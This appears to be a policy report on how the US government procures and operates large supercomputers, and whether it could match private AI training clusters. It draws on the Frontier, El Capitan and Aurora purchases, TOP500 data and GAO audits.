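# Government procurement and operation of large-scale computing for AI training

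## What AI training requires and how the US government buys computers

The US government has bought large computers for science and weapons research since the 1940s, and three of the five fastest supercomputers on the public world ranking are at Department of Energy (DOE) laboratories. But private companies finance, build and run the clusters that train the most capable AI models. Anyone proposing a state-run AI project needs to know whether the federal government could do the same under its purchasing rules and yearly budgets, because the project would need the computing before it could train a model.

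In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to match people across all kinds of mental work. The computer scientist Dan Reed has called for governments to invest in advanced computing on a scale that rivals the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. Lockwood, who worked on national scientific supercomputers and then on Microsoft's AI training systems, disputes the comparison in *HPC In An AI World*, a commentary on Reed's essay of the same title. Lockwood points out that both projects had a fixed goal and a finite amount of work. Lockwood sees computing as closer to an oil reserve, and nobody has settled whether a public reserve should be one large machine or many small ones. Lockwood also cites the Chinese company DeepSeek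 as evidence that good engineering can replace some of the hardware. A state project might therefore need less computing, though the leading AI companies have kept enlarging their clusters.

### The parts of a training cluster

A training cluster is a large set of accelerator chips that work together on one model. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), although Google and Amazon also use accelerators of their own design. Each chip has its own fast memory, and a modern rack can hold several dozen chips. In every training step, each chip processes its share of the data or its slice of the model, and the chips then exchange results before the next step can begin. One slow link or failed server can hold up thousands of chips, so a cluster needs a much faster network than an ordinary data centre does. It also needs storage for the training data and for checkpoints, saved copies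 of the partly trained model that allow a run to resume after a failure.

Reed's *HPC In An AI World* describes the basic unit of design as a whole rack, with cooling, power delivery and mechanical layout engineered to fit. A buyer therefore has to plan the chips and the building together and secure an electricity supply for both. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent to the power that the computing equipment draws, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI data centres.

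A frontier-scale cluster is as large as those used to train the most capable models of the day. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest site in November 2026 was New Carlisle, which Amazon operates for Anthropic, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for computing equipment. Colossus 2 was second, with about 946 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

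The government's machines are far smaller. TOP500 (2026), a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, lists El Capitan, the fastest US government machine, at 29.7 megawatts. The three fastest DOE machines together use 93 megawatts. Epoch AI counts the power a site can draw, while TOP500 counts the power a machine uses. AI data centres typically run at 60 to 80 percent of capacity, and even at 60 percent, New Carlisle would draw more than six times as much power as the three DOE machines combined. A company may also divide a site between training and serving customers, so the site's capacity is the most power a training run there could use.

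Epoch AI also measures sites in H100 equivalents, a unit that its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 GPU. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1, the predecessor of Colossus 2, reached 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024. At that rate, the record would reach about 1.3 million by November 2026. A government trying to match the largest site would face a target that more than triples each year.

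### Exaflops and low-precision arithmetic

Supercomputer centres state the speed of their machines in exaflops. One exaflop is a billion billion arithmetic operations per second. An exascale machine reaches this speed on 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant decimal digits. Simulations of weather, materials or nuclear weapons often need that precision because small rounding errors can build up over millions of successive steps.

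AI training needs much less numerical precision. Developers do most of the arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, which have two or three significant digits in the most common training format, and increasingly on 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers. Each training step makes a small correction to the model, estimated from a sample of the data, so a little extra rounding error seldom matters. The software keeps more digits where it would matter, as in long running totals. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less traffic to and from memory, so designers can fit many more operations into the same chip. Nvidia rates one version of the H100 at about 67 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers and about 990 trillion on 16-bit numbers. A hundred thousand such chips have a theoretical peak of roughly 7 exaflops at 64-bit precision and 99 at 16-bit, so an exaflop figure is of little use without the precision.

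TOP500 ranks machines by their score on High Performance Linpack (HPL), a test in which the machine solves a very large set of linear equations. Solving *n* equations in *n* unknowns takes about (2/3)*n*³ operations, and the score is that number divided by the time taken. The rules require true 64-bit arithmetic and exclude the Ozaki scheme, a method that reaches the same accuracy faster by combining low-precision operations (Lockwood, 2025, *SC'25 recap*).

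A companion test, HPL-MxP, lets the machine do most of the calculation at lower precision and then refine the answer. El Capitan scores 16.7 exaflops on it, Aurora 11.6 and Frontier 11.4, according to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), a Russian trade report. These scores are 8 to 12 times what the same DOE machines achieve at 64 bits. LineShine, the Chinese machine that leads the main ranking, has no accelerators. It came fourth on HPL-MxP in June 2026 with 7.92 exaflops, only 3.6 times its 64-bit score.

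HPL-MxP is still a poor guide to AI training. The test has a machine solve equations rather than train a model, and its rules only loosely restrict the choice of precision. Lockwood reports that a Japanese institute ran the test on one machine at both 16 and 8 bits, and that the machine then held both sixth and tenth place.

### The November 2026 ranking and what is missing from it

TOP500 (2026) released its latest edition on 16 November 2026. The top ten had not changed since June, and five machines exceeded one exaflop on the 64-bit test.

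| Rank | Machine | Site | 64-bit score (exaflops) | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LineShine | National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, China | 2.198 | 42.2 |
| 2 | El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, California | 1.809 | 29.7 |
| 3 | Frontier | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Tennessee | 1.353 | 24.6 |
| 4 | Aurora | Argonne National Laboratory, Illinois | 1.012 | 38.7 |
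| 5 | JUPITER Booster | Jülich Supercomputing Centre, Germany | 1.000 | 15.8 |

Only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the fewest in the history of the list. The Next Platform (2025) had counted 45 new systems a year earlier. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported that the United States still had the most entries, with 163.

Entry to the list is voluntary, and the companies with the largest AI clusters mostly stay out, so the low turnover does not mean that the world is building fewer large computers. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, is the only machine in the top ten from a hyperscaler, a company that builds and runs data centres at the largest commercial scale. Открытые системы cites an Epoch AI estimate that five US hyperscalers held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The list's organisers say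 that growth has moved to AI data centres.

Companies have little reason to take part. A full run ties up the machine for hours. JUPITER's record attempt took two hours and seven minutes on all 5,884 of its nodes, according to Lockwood. The resulting 64-bit score has little bearing on AI work. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to*, calls the test a distraction for the owners of private clusters. The Next Platform notes that some operators run it while checking a new system but never submit the result.

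Chip supply may also be holding the list back. When TOP500 presented its ranking at a November 2025 conference, Erich Strohmaier, one of its founders, said that systems with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs were only starting to appear, and suggested that scientific centres felt uneasy about the chip. Lockwood, who works for a company that sells storage to AI firms, thinks the centres could not get it because Nvidia filled the hyperscalers' orders first, but offers no order data. If Lockwood is right, more money alone may not get a federal buyer the chips, since it would have to get ahead of larger and more regular customers.

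### Who does what in a federal purchase

No single federal official can decide to buy a supercomputer. Congress appropriates the money, usually one fiscal year at a time. The appropriation grants budget authority, which is legal permission to make commitments that will lead to spending. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, prepares the president's request to Congress and sets the scoring rules, which determine how much budget authority an agency must have when it signs a lease or a long contract.

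A federal computing programme needs money from Congress even when the president has ordered it. In 2015 an executive order told ten agencies to carry out a national computing initiative, with an exascale machine among its goals. Agency officials later told Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that they had generally received no money for the resulting plan and had worked through existing programmes, according to GAO's *High-Performance Computing*. DOE worked on a much larger scale than the other agencies, obligating $2.2 billion for exascale computing from fiscal year 2016 through 2020, including work on three machines. Any larger AI programme would also depend on Congress for funding.

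DOE sponsors the largest civilian and nuclear-weapons machines through two branches. Its Office of Science pays for those at Oak Ridge and Argonne, which serve open research. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, pays for those at Livermore.

DOE owns these laboratories but hires a management and operating (M&O) contractor to run each one day to day. The contractor may be a company, a university or a non-profit. UT-Battelle, a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the non-profit Battelle, runs Oak Ridge. A company that the University of Chicago set up for the purpose runs Argonne, and a consortium called Lawrence Livermore National Security runs Livermore. The M&O contractor employs the engineers who specify a new machine and the purchasing staff who choose the vendor. It also signs most of the supercomputer contracts, and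 DOE covers the cost.

The deal with the computer vendor is therefore legally a subcontract, so the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for purchases by federal agencies, does not govern it directly. The M&O contractor follows a purchasing system that DOE has approved and writes certain federal clauses into the subcontract. A losing bidder normally cannot protest to GAO, though it could if an agency had made the award. The laboratory's staff are also outside the civil service and its pay scales, and many of them work on one machine after another. DOE officials must still consent to the largest subcontracts and approve the project as a whole.

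### The stages of a supercomputer purchase

A purchase starts with a statement of mission need, in which the sponsor explains what work the existing machines cannot do. For a capital project, DOE approves this statement at Critical Decision 0 (CD-0), the first of five formal approvals. CD-1 settles the general approach and a cost range. CD-2 fixes the scope, budget and schedule against which DOE will judge the project. CD-3 allows construction or the main purchasing to go ahead, and CD-4 marks completion. Officials can combine these steps or release money early for items with long delivery times.

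Meanwhile the laboratory prepares a request for proposals. Its staff gather requirements from researchers, turn some of the researchers' programs into benchmark tests, and often show vendors a draft of the request. Vendors commonly offer chips that do not yet exist, since delivery is years away. The laboratory compares the bids on technical merit, price and risk, negotiates with the winner and makes the award. It may also pay for non-recurring engineering, which is one-off development work that adapts a product to the laboratory's needs.

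These early stages alone can take years. According to Lockwood, the purchase of Discovery, Oak Ridge's next large system, became public in 2023, and the laboratory announced the machine in late October 2025. At the pace Epoch AI has measured, the largest AI data centre grows roughly tenfold in two years. A laboratory that sized its machine to match the AI frontier at the time of the request would be far behind by the time it awarded the contract, unless the contract allowed it to enlarge the order.

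Between contract award and delivery, the laboratory prepares the hall, often adding power lines and cooling equipment, while programmers adapt their software on small early systems. The racks arrive in batches, and the vendor assembles them. The machine must then pass the tests set in the contract, which cover its functions, its speed and its ability to run for long periods without failing. When it passes, the laboratory takes it over. This step is called acceptance, and a large share of the payment usually depends on it.

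Lockwood's *HPC In An AI World* regards this stage as a handicap. It contrasts year-long acceptance tests and hundred-page statements of work with the habits of AI companies, which put equipment to use at once and share the work of fixing it with their suppliers. Some of the companies' investments fail. Lockwood describes AI supercomputers that cost billions of dollars and were obsolete before they came online, and their owners used the GPUs to run finished models instead. A company with paying customers can absorb a mistake this way, but a laboratory has promised Congress a particular machine for a particular mission, and the acceptance test is its main protection against paying in full for something less. Lockwood concedes that laboratories already share more of the risk than their paperwork suggests, citing Aurora, a troubled machine that Argonne put into service anyway.

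After a laboratory accepts a machine, a few selected teams usually try it out before it opens to general use. At Oak Ridge and Argonne, researchers then compete for computing time, while El Capitan serves mainly classified weapons work. Many projects share each machine. A frontier training run can occupy an entire cluster for weeks or months, so a government would first need to move other users off an existing machine to train a frontier model on it.

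## Frontier and El Capitan

The US government bought its two fastest computers, Frontier and El Capitan, through a single joint procurement. Oak Ridge opened Frontier to all its research programmes in April 2023, five years after the request for bids, and Livermore moved El Capitan to classified weapons work in 2025. Each contract was worth about $600 million. No other part of the government has more practice at buying such machines, so a federal AI programme would probably start from these laboratories' methods.

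### How three laboratories came to buy together

In 2012, three national laboratories that each needed a new supercomputer in 2017 or 2018 began buying jointly as CORAL, the Collaboration of Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore. Coghlan and Bland (2014) explained the arrangement to a DOE advisory committee in *Acquisition of the next generation Leadership Systems*. Livermore issued one request for proposals for all three laboratories, which planned to award five contracts from it. They would jointly manage two contracts for non-recurring engineering, and each laboratory would negotiate and manage the contract for its own computer. Vendors had one request to answer instead of three, and the laboratories could pool their research money and experts.

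The laboratories also wanted two different designs. They expected competition between designs to hold prices down, and if one failed badly, the laboratory that had ordered it could switch to the other.

Eight teams of specialists reviewed the bids, covering subjects such as hardware, file systems and project management. Each team had three people from each CORAL laboratory and one from another weapons laboratory. They read the bids for three weeks and then met for two days. A buying team of managers, technical leaders and purchasing staff chose the pair of proposals that together offered the best value. Projected speed on the laboratories' own programs counted most, and price was one of seven criteria.

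The contracts covered chips that nobody had finished designing, so CORAL set few mandatory requirements and many targets, meaning performance levels that both sides thought reachable if the engineering work succeeded. After the vendor did that work, the laboratory studied the results and made a go/no-go decision, and a "go" made the targets binding. This let a laboratory sign years in advance without knowing how fast the chip would be, and the vendor did not have to guarantee performance that it could not yet test.

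The first round had mixed results. IBM built Summit for Oak Ridge and Sierra for Livermore. Both used Nvidia GPUs and were running in 2018. Argonne's machine, Aurora, departed so far from its plan that DOE and Intel changed the contract in 2017.

### The second round

Oak Ridge ran the second round. Its advance notice, published in SAM Daily (2018) in February, described a single request for proposals covering both the machines and the engineering work. Energy Secretary Rick Perry announced the request on 9 April, and the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Rick Perry Announces $1.8 Billion Initiative for New Supercomputers* (2018) put its value at up to $1.8 billion. Oak Ridge and Livermore would each get a machine costing $400 million to $600 million, and Argonne might get an upgrade or a third machine. The Department of Energy (DOE) had not secured all of this money and warned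 that future amounts depended on Congress. The total did not include the $320 million that DOE's Exascale Computing Project had that year, mostly for software, according to insideHPC's *DOE Issues RFP for Exascale Supercomputers* (2018).

The Next Platform's *Bidders Off And Running After $1.8 Billion DOE Exascale Super Deals* describes the terms set by Oak Ridge and Livermore. The laboratories thought they would need a peak of at least 1.3 exaflops. They required at least 8 petabytes of memory and a design that they could scale up or down to fit the budget. They preferred a machine that drew 20 to 30 megawatts and set a limit of 40, because they could not deliver more power to a single machine and could hardly afford more.

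About 150 experts from six laboratories met in late 2018 to review the technical proposals for Frontier, according to *Update on Exascale Systems* (Whitt, 2022), a briefing by the head of the project. Cray, a specialist supercomputer maker, won the contracts for both Frontier and El Capitan in 2019. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) bought Cray later that year and took over the work. AMD supplied the processors for both machines.

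The terms required Frontier to differ in architecture from Aurora but let El Capitan resemble either. Cray's cabinets, network and system software still went into all three (Huotari, 2019, *NNSA signs $600 million contract to build its first exascale supercomputer*), because Cray was also Intel's subcontractor on Aurora. The machines differed mainly in their chips, and a serious fault in Cray's network would have affected every exascale machine DOE had on order. DOE may have had little choice. The Next Platform observed that rising prices had made it hard to find even two lead contractors with enough money to take on such work.

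### Frontier from request to general use

The Department of Energy announced the Frontier contract on 7 May 2019, valuing it at more than $600 million and promising a speed above 1.5 exaflops (Department of Energy, 2019). AnandTech's *US Dept. of Energy Announces Frontier Supercomputer* split the price into more than $500 million for the system and $100 million for research and development (non-recurring engineering). The contract also covered several smaller early systems, a centre for adapting software and some years of support (Oak Ridge Today).

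| Step | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Request for proposals | February 2018 | 9 April 2018 |
| Award | Vendor selection in May 2018 | Contract announced 7 May 2019 |
| Site work | Ready for delivery in 2021 | 2019 to 2021 |
| First hardware of the main machine | 2021 | July 2021 |
| Last cabinet | Summer 2021 | 18 October 2021 |
| First TOP500 entry | Debut in 2021 | 30 May 2022 |
| Acceptance | 2022 | December 2022 |
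| General use | 2022 | 5 April 2023 |

Choosing a vendor for Frontier and negotiating took 13 months. The last cabinet arrived 29 months later, and every user programme had access almost 18 months after that. Frontier met its planned year for acceptance, but only just. The date for general use slipped twice. *Pioneering Frontier* (2021), from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which runs the machine, still gave 2022 as the date for full user operations. By March 2022 the laboratory had settled on 1 January 2023, according to insideHPC's *Oak Ridge* (2022), but it missed that date by three months.

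The finished machine has 9,408 nodes in 74 cabinets. Each node holds one AMD processor and four AMD GPUs, for a total of 37,632 GPUs. The machine can draw up to 29 megawatts. Whitt puts the overhead for cooling and other services at only 3 percent, because Oak Ridge cools every component with water as warm as 32°C.

Oak Ridge had to rebuild part of its computing centre to house Frontier. Staff first shut down Titan, an older supercomputer, and removed almost half a million pounds of its components, Whitt recalled in an interview for the Exascale Computing Project's *Frontier*. Contractors then prepared the hall for 40 megawatts of power and cooling, which required new power lines across the campus.

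Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Super construction at super scale* describes the building work for Frontier. Crews demolished existing structures to make room for a cooling plant, which pumps 6,000 to 10,000 gallons of water a minute over the roof. Each cabinet weighs four tons, more than most floors can bear, so crews drilled through an occupied building to set foundations on bedrock. They often had no original drawings of the pipes and cables that had accumulated underground over 75 years of use. A 24-inch pipe burst during a pressure test, which delayed the work by three weeks. Bart Hammontree, who managed the renovation, said that nobody knew at the start exactly what Frontier would look like. The laboratory had to start building anyway, because a finished machine would have sat idle without power or cooling.

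### El Capitan from request to classified use

El Capitan had the same request for proposals and the same vendor as Frontier, but it took about two years longer. Livermore's contractor signed two subcontracts with Cray, according to an April 2021 GAO audit of the purchase. One, from April 2019, paid up to $105 million for research and development. NNSA expected to cover about half of that through Livermore, while the Office of Science paid the rest through Oak Ridge. Since Cray was building both machines and the two sponsors shared the bill, this may be largely the same engineering work that accounts for $100 million of Frontier's price, so adding the two figures could count it twice.

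The other subcontract, signed in July 2019, covered the machine itself, for up to $523 million. NNSA expected to spend about $559 million of the two subcontracts' combined ceiling of $628 million. In its budget request, it estimated the cost of the whole programme at $600 million, excluding site preparation. NNSA's three previous supercomputers had cost a total of $473 million.

| Step | Planned | Actual |
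|---|---|---|
| Request for proposals | February 2018 | 9 April 2018 |
| Award | Vendor selection in May 2018 | July 2019, announced 13 August |
| Go/no-go decision | December 2020 | Moved to February 2022 |
| Power and cooling upgrade | Before installation | Finished in 2022 |
| First hardware of the main machine | 2022 | July 2023 |
| Full machine on the open network | September 2023 | First TOP500 entry in November 2024 |
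| Classified use | March 2024 | 2025 |

The 2018 terms listed 2023 as the expected acceptance year for El Capitan. The machine entered the TOP500 in November 2024 at 1.742 exaflops, replacing Frontier in first place. Livermore held a dedication ceremony in January 2025 and let open science projects use the machine briefly before it moved to the classified network.

El Capitan has 44,544 AMD MI300A chips, each combining a CPU and a GPU in one package with shared memory. NNSA expected the machine to draw 29.3 megawatts, and TOP500 lists it at 29.7. Livermore raised the power supply to its computing centre from 45 to 85 megawatts in a separate construction project that cost about $100 million. The added 40 megawatts equalled the maximum the 2018 terms allowed for one machine.

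AMD began selling the MI300A in December 2023, three months after NNSA had planned to have all of El Capitan running. The wait for the chip probably explains much of the delay. The wait was partly NNSA's choice, because the agency had deliberately postponed deciding on the machine's design.

### What the long lead time bought

The first public description of the El Capitan contract, in August 2019, did not say whose processors the machine would use. Livermore and Cray kept negotiating the design for almost a year, a postponement NNSA officials called late binding, and changed the subcontract on 29 July 2020. NNSA officials told GAO that the change would make the machine much faster at no extra cost. The original specification was a peak of 1.3 exaflops, and El Capitan now has about 2.8. On a budget of $600 million, that is about $215 per teraflop (a trillion operations per second), compared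 with $1,320 for Sierra. The budget also works out to about $13,500 per accelerator, including its share of the rest of the system.

Frontier gained in a similar way. Cray had planned more than 100 cabinets for a peak above 1.5 exaflops, but HPE delivered about 2 exaflops in 74 cabinets because the chips had improved in the meantime. The lead time also made Oak Ridge one of the first buyers to receive Frontier's GPU, the MI250X. AMD launched it in November 2021, weeks after the laboratory had received its last cabinet. A buyer who waited for the launch before starting a competition would have received its machine years later.

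Much of that advantage disappeared during testing. By the time all of Oak Ridge's user programmes could work on Frontier, the MI250X had been on the market for 17 months, and Nvidia was already shipping the H100. This loss would matter more to an AI developer than to a weapons laboratory. NNSA planned to run El Capitan until 2029, and its simulations will still be useful as the machine ages, while a developer training frontier models competes with rivals that use newer chips.

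Price protection may have been worth as much as early access. Livermore's contractor agreed to a price ceiling in 2019, before the AI boom made accelerators scarce and expensive. Neither side could have known the boom was coming. A vendor negotiating today would know what other buyers would pay for its chips, so the next buyer may not get similar terms.

Oak Ridge chose eight research applications for Frontier in 2019, and small teams of scientists, laboratory staff and vendor engineers began to rewrite them. Most had run on Nvidia's chips, so the teams had to convert them to AMD's programming tools. In November 2021 the first groups got access to Crusher, a 192-node test system with the same hardware and software as Frontier. Geist (2022) reported in *Update on Frontier Exascale System and Early Science* that about 800 more users joined in January 2022, and that vendor engineers worked alongside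 the early teams at two events in February.

The results varied widely. Cholla, an astrophysics program, ran 15 times as fast as it had on Summit, with new hardware contributing a factor of three and better software a factor of five. A program for modelling flow through porous materials was only slightly faster on half of a new GPU than on a whole old one, and software faults still blocked a few others. When Frontier opened fully in April 2023, more than 1,200 researchers could start on more than 160 problems, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Exascale blastoff* credits the early teams with getting the machine ready by then. Livermore planned three pilot systems for the same purpose, each closer to El Capitan's final design than the last.

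### What it cost

A laboratory that orders an unfinished product may never receive it, and CORAL's staged contracts protected better against losing money than against delay. The two El Capitan subcontracts divided the work into 105 milestones, and Livermore paid for each only after checking it. By August 2020 the vendor had completed ten and received $11.3 million, less than 2 percent of the combined ceiling. But if NNSA had cancelled at the go/no-go point in February 2022, it would have had to start over almost four years after the request for proposals, with work on the new power and cooling already under way and its older machines near retirement.

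The parts shortage of 2020 and 2021 threatened Frontier's schedule. HPE began ordering components just as the pandemic disrupted chip supplies, and many suppliers added 6 to 12 months to their delivery times. Frontier needed about 60 million parts of 685 kinds. Shortages affected 167 kinds, and shortages of 12 of those kept HPE from building even the first cabinet. The main trouble was with common parts rather than exotic processors. Geist lists voltage regulators, oscillators and power modules, which car and television makers also needed.

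HPE and AMD had 15 people whose only job was to find parts or substitutes. They called every supplier weekly, sometimes daily, and searched warehouses for small quantities of stock. Between the end of April and mid-July 2021, they cut the list from 167 kinds of parts to two. By 15 July, HPE had enough of one oscillator, which the network needed, for only 63 of the 74 cabinets, and finding the remaining 8,000 or so took three more weeks. The last parts arrived on the morning that workers assembled the final node. The shortages delayed the end of delivery from summer to autumn. Whitt told OLCF that transformers for the building were also late.

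Oak Ridge worked with its sponsor to obtain a rating for Frontier under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, and DOE later extended it to Aurora and El Capitan. Suppliers must fill rated orders before unrated ones, an advantage private buyers do not normally have. A federal AI programme could ask for the same rating, which would partly address the concern that hyperscalers get chips first. However, Geist credits the rating only with helping to prioritise orders for parts in the United States, and Frontier's missing parts came from dozens of suppliers around the world. Taking tens of thousands of scarce GPUs from paying customers would also be a far larger intervention than finding 8,000 oscillators.

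The shortage delayed Frontier by a few months, and getting the assembled machine to work reliably took longer. Installers had to connect 81,000 cables. Staff then repaired hardware and adjusted software by day and ran benchmarks at night. Scott Atchley, one of the scientists, was up before dawn on 27 May 2022 to watch for the next failure, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Journey to Frontier*. That morning's run succeeded, reaching 1.1 exaflops on 9,248 of the 9,408 nodes, just in time for the new TOP500 list.

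Frontier was still suffering frequent hardware faults in October 2022, after its successful benchmark run. Whitt told insideHPC that the GPUs accounted for only part of the trouble and that new machines usually had such early failures, but conceded that Frontier's size made them somewhat harder to deal with (*Frontier Testing and Tuning Problems Downplayed by Oak Ridge*, 2022). The laboratory accepted the machine two months later (Melesse Vergara, *Frontier Status and Updates*, 2023).

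### The 2021 audit of El Capitan

GAO's audit dealt mainly with an earlier step, the analysis of alternatives, in which an agency compares the costs and risks of several ways to meet a need before committing to one. In January 2018, Livermore's staff listed five options: buy nothing more, rent cloud computing, upgrade existing machines, buy a system of ordinary commercial components, or buy an advanced supercomputer. They chose the supercomputer.

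GAO's auditors scored this work against 22 good practices. The work fully met one, listing a diverse set of alternatives. It partially met six, minimally met eight and did not meet seven. The auditors then combined the scores into four overall judgements.

| Quality | GAO's rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | Partially met | Incomplete cost estimates that ignored inflation |
| Well documented | Minimally met | Options described too briefly to compare |
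| Unbiased | Minimally met | NNSA had already decided to buy a supercomputer |
| Credible | Minimally met | Selection criteria written around the preferred option |

The analysis was worse in its details than the ratings suggest. The team had no schedule for it, and officials could not say how long it had taken. All the team members were technical experts, and none were trained in project management or cost estimating. The cost range for the chosen option came straight from vendors' replies to an inquiry. The document ruled out the cloud because of security and cost but never described what a cloud system would have to do. Officials told GAO that they had treated the exercise as a formality because they considered an exascale machine the only workable option.

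NNSA may well have been right to buy El Capitan. It estimates that one detailed weapon simulation takes 259 days on Sierra and 16 to 32 days on El Capitan, and in 2018 no commercial cloud offered an exascale machine for classified nuclear work. GAO criticised the process but did not argue that NNSA should have bought something else. Still, a proper analysis would also have covered how large the machine needed to be and whether its benefits justified $600 million. These questions would be harder to dismiss for an AI cluster that cost many times as much, because companies already rent out suitable hardware.

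GAO also objected that Livermore had done the analysis itself, with input from the two other weapons laboratories. To prevent conflicts of interest, NNSA's rules required someone independent of the contractor that would run the project, and Livermore was managing the purchase and would house the machine. Its management and operating contractor, Lawrence Livermore National Security, is a joint venture headed by the University of California and Bechtel, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor's *GAO Urges Better Vetting for NNSA’s High-Performance Computer Purchases* (2021). NNSA replied that two outside reviewers had checked the costs, but they did so after the analysis and looked only at bids for the option Livermore had already picked.

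GAO judged the purchase itself more favourably. NNSA followed all five of the practices GAO examined for tracking cost, progress and risk, but fully followed only two of the five for managing requirements. The vendor kept careful track of 468 detailed requirements, but NNSA had not updated its programme plan since early 2018, so the plan did not show which mission needs the technical requirements were meant to serve.

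### Whether a supercomputer is a capital asset

NNSA's main defence was that El Capitan was not a capital asset project, as a DOE acquisition official had declared in a February 2018 memo. DOE Order 413.3B, which sets out the critical decisions from CD-0 to CD-4, applies to capital asset projects. NNSA later told GAO that it would require an independent analysis only for capital assets. It does not count most of a supercomputer purchase as a capital acquisition because it views these purchases mainly as research and development.

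The argument has some merit, since much of the early work on El Capitan went into unfinished technology. But DOE defines capital assets to include equipment with a useful life of two years or more, and NNSA planned to run El Capitan for about six. GAO replied that the exemption covered only the order. The same memo had recommended that the programme follow NNSA's other purchasing rules, which also called for an independent analysis. GAO also warned that if NNSA kept its classification, the promise of independence would never apply to a supercomputer.

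The classification would also matter for a federal AI cluster. If the cluster counted as research, it could skip some of the approvals that slow a capital project, although its building and power supply would probably still need them. But it would also lose some of the checks that might catch a bad decision early, and it would cost much more than El Capitan.

NNSA changed its approach in 2025, when the new head of its computing programme, recently hired from elsewhere in the government, ordered a full analysis for the next system, according to GAO's follow-up. Only federal employees sat on the analysis team, and the weapons laboratories could provide only technical support. A review board drawn from other DOE offices and laboratories outside NNSA confirmed the need for the machine in October 2025 and recommended in December that the analysis proceed. The team considered nine alternatives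 and endorsed two. In May 2026 the board found the methods and results valid.

GAO has since closed all three of its recommendations as implemented. The new machine, which NNSA calls FCR-30, is still at an early stage. NNSA told Livermore to draw up a procurement plan that could combine the two endorsed approaches, and the laboratory submitted it on 29 June 2026, about eight months after the board's first approval. The record for the largest AI data centre has recently doubled in slightly less time than that.

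## Aurora's redesigns and delays

Argonne National Laboratory ordered Aurora in 2015 for delivery in 2018. Intel cancelled the original chip, DOE replaced the order with one for a much faster machine, and Intel then fell behind again on the new chips. Intel installed the last of the machine's processors in June 2023, and the laboratory opened it to researchers in January 2025. Argonne bought Aurora under much the same procurement rules that Oak Ridge used for Frontier, so comparing the two can help separate the effect of the rules from that of the supplier.

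### The first order

Argonne ordered Aurora in the first CORAL round, in which Oak Ridge and Livermore ordered Summit and Sierra. *Argonne's Aurora Exascale Computer* (Coghlan, 2019), by the project's director, describes a contract with Intel for two machines. Theta, a small system with a chip that was nearly ready, would serve as an interim machine for researchers until Aurora replaced Mira, an IBM machine from 2012. Aurora would use Knights Hill, a later chip in the same Intel family, Xeon Phi. Xeon Phi chips had dozens of fairly simple processor cores and did the work that GPUs did in Summit and Sierra.

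Aurora was to cost about $200 million and reach a peak of 180 petaflops, or 0.18 exaflops, according to The Next Platform. It would have had more than 50,000 nodes and drawn about 13 megawatts (Feldman (2017), in *Retooled Aurora Supercomputer Will Be Americas First Exascale System*). Intel was the prime contractor, with Cray as its subcontractor for the system design. Intel was also to supply the network, so nearly every critical part depended on one company.

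Theta arrived in 2016, well ahead of schedule, but Intel cancelled Knights Hill in 2017. Knights Hill needed Intel's 10-nanometre manufacturing process, which was running years late. Feldman considered the process the most likely cause of the trouble, but also suggested that Intel had prioritised its AI chips or had run into problems with the network.

DOE had its own reasons for changing the order. In 2016 it began asking vendors whether they could deliver an exascale machine early, and then moved its target date from 2023 to 2021. By May 2017, before the cancellation was public, its budget request already described a different machine for Argonne. The Next Platform quotes the request as calling for more than an exaflop, a design well suited to machine learning, and an architecture unlike Oak Ridge's. Under 2017, Coghlan lists both the Knights Hill delay and DOE's instruction that Argonne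 give up the 180-petaflop machine and aim for exascale in 2021. Intel's late chip ruined the old plan, but DOE also took the opportunity to order a far more ambitious machine, so Intel does not bear all the blame for the first three-year slip.

### The choice in 2017

CORAL's terms let Argonne stop at the go/no-go decision or switch to the other two laboratories' design. Argonne could also wait for Intel or accept a different Intel chip. Except in the last row, the dates below are rough estimates based on the schedules of comparable machines.

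| Response | Likely machine | Open to all users |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for Knights Hill | 180 petaflops | 2021 or later |
| Switch to Summit's design | About 200 petaflops | 2020 |
| Cancel and hold a new competition | Exascale | 2023 |
| Amend Intel's contract | Exascale | Planned for 2022, actually January 2025 |

Waiting for Intel's delayed manufacturing process would have had little benefit. Intel did not get the process working until 2019, and Argonne would then have received a machine slower than the one Oak Ridge had been running since 2018.

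Argonne could have had a substitute sooner. A copy of Summit, whose IBM processors and Nvidia GPUs were entering production, would have carried little technical risk. An existing Intel chip might also have worked. The Next Platform calculated that the original plan implied about 3.6 teraflops per node, while the fastest Xeon Phi already on sale delivered 3.46. A machine built from that chip could have come close to the promised speed, though it would probably have needed more than 13 megawatts. Either choice would have left Argonne without an exascale machine, and copying Summit would also have ended the policy of buying two different designs.

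A new competition would have taken about five years, judging by Frontier. If Argonne had dropped Intel and bought through the joint request of April 2018 at Frontier's pace, its researchers would have had an exascale machine in April 2023, almost two years earlier than they did. Nobody could have known this in 2017, when Intel was offering a machine in 2021. Intel might have won the new competition anyway, since DOE still wanted Argonne's machine to differ from Oak Ridge's.

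DOE chose to keep Intel and Cray and change the machine. Feldman reports that a review committee endorsed the plan in 2017, praising its "bold strategy and innovation" and finding "a credible path to success". The Next Platform was more doubtful at the time, warning that DOE was taking one risk with a completely new architecture and another by bringing the date forward two years.

### A new machine under the old contract

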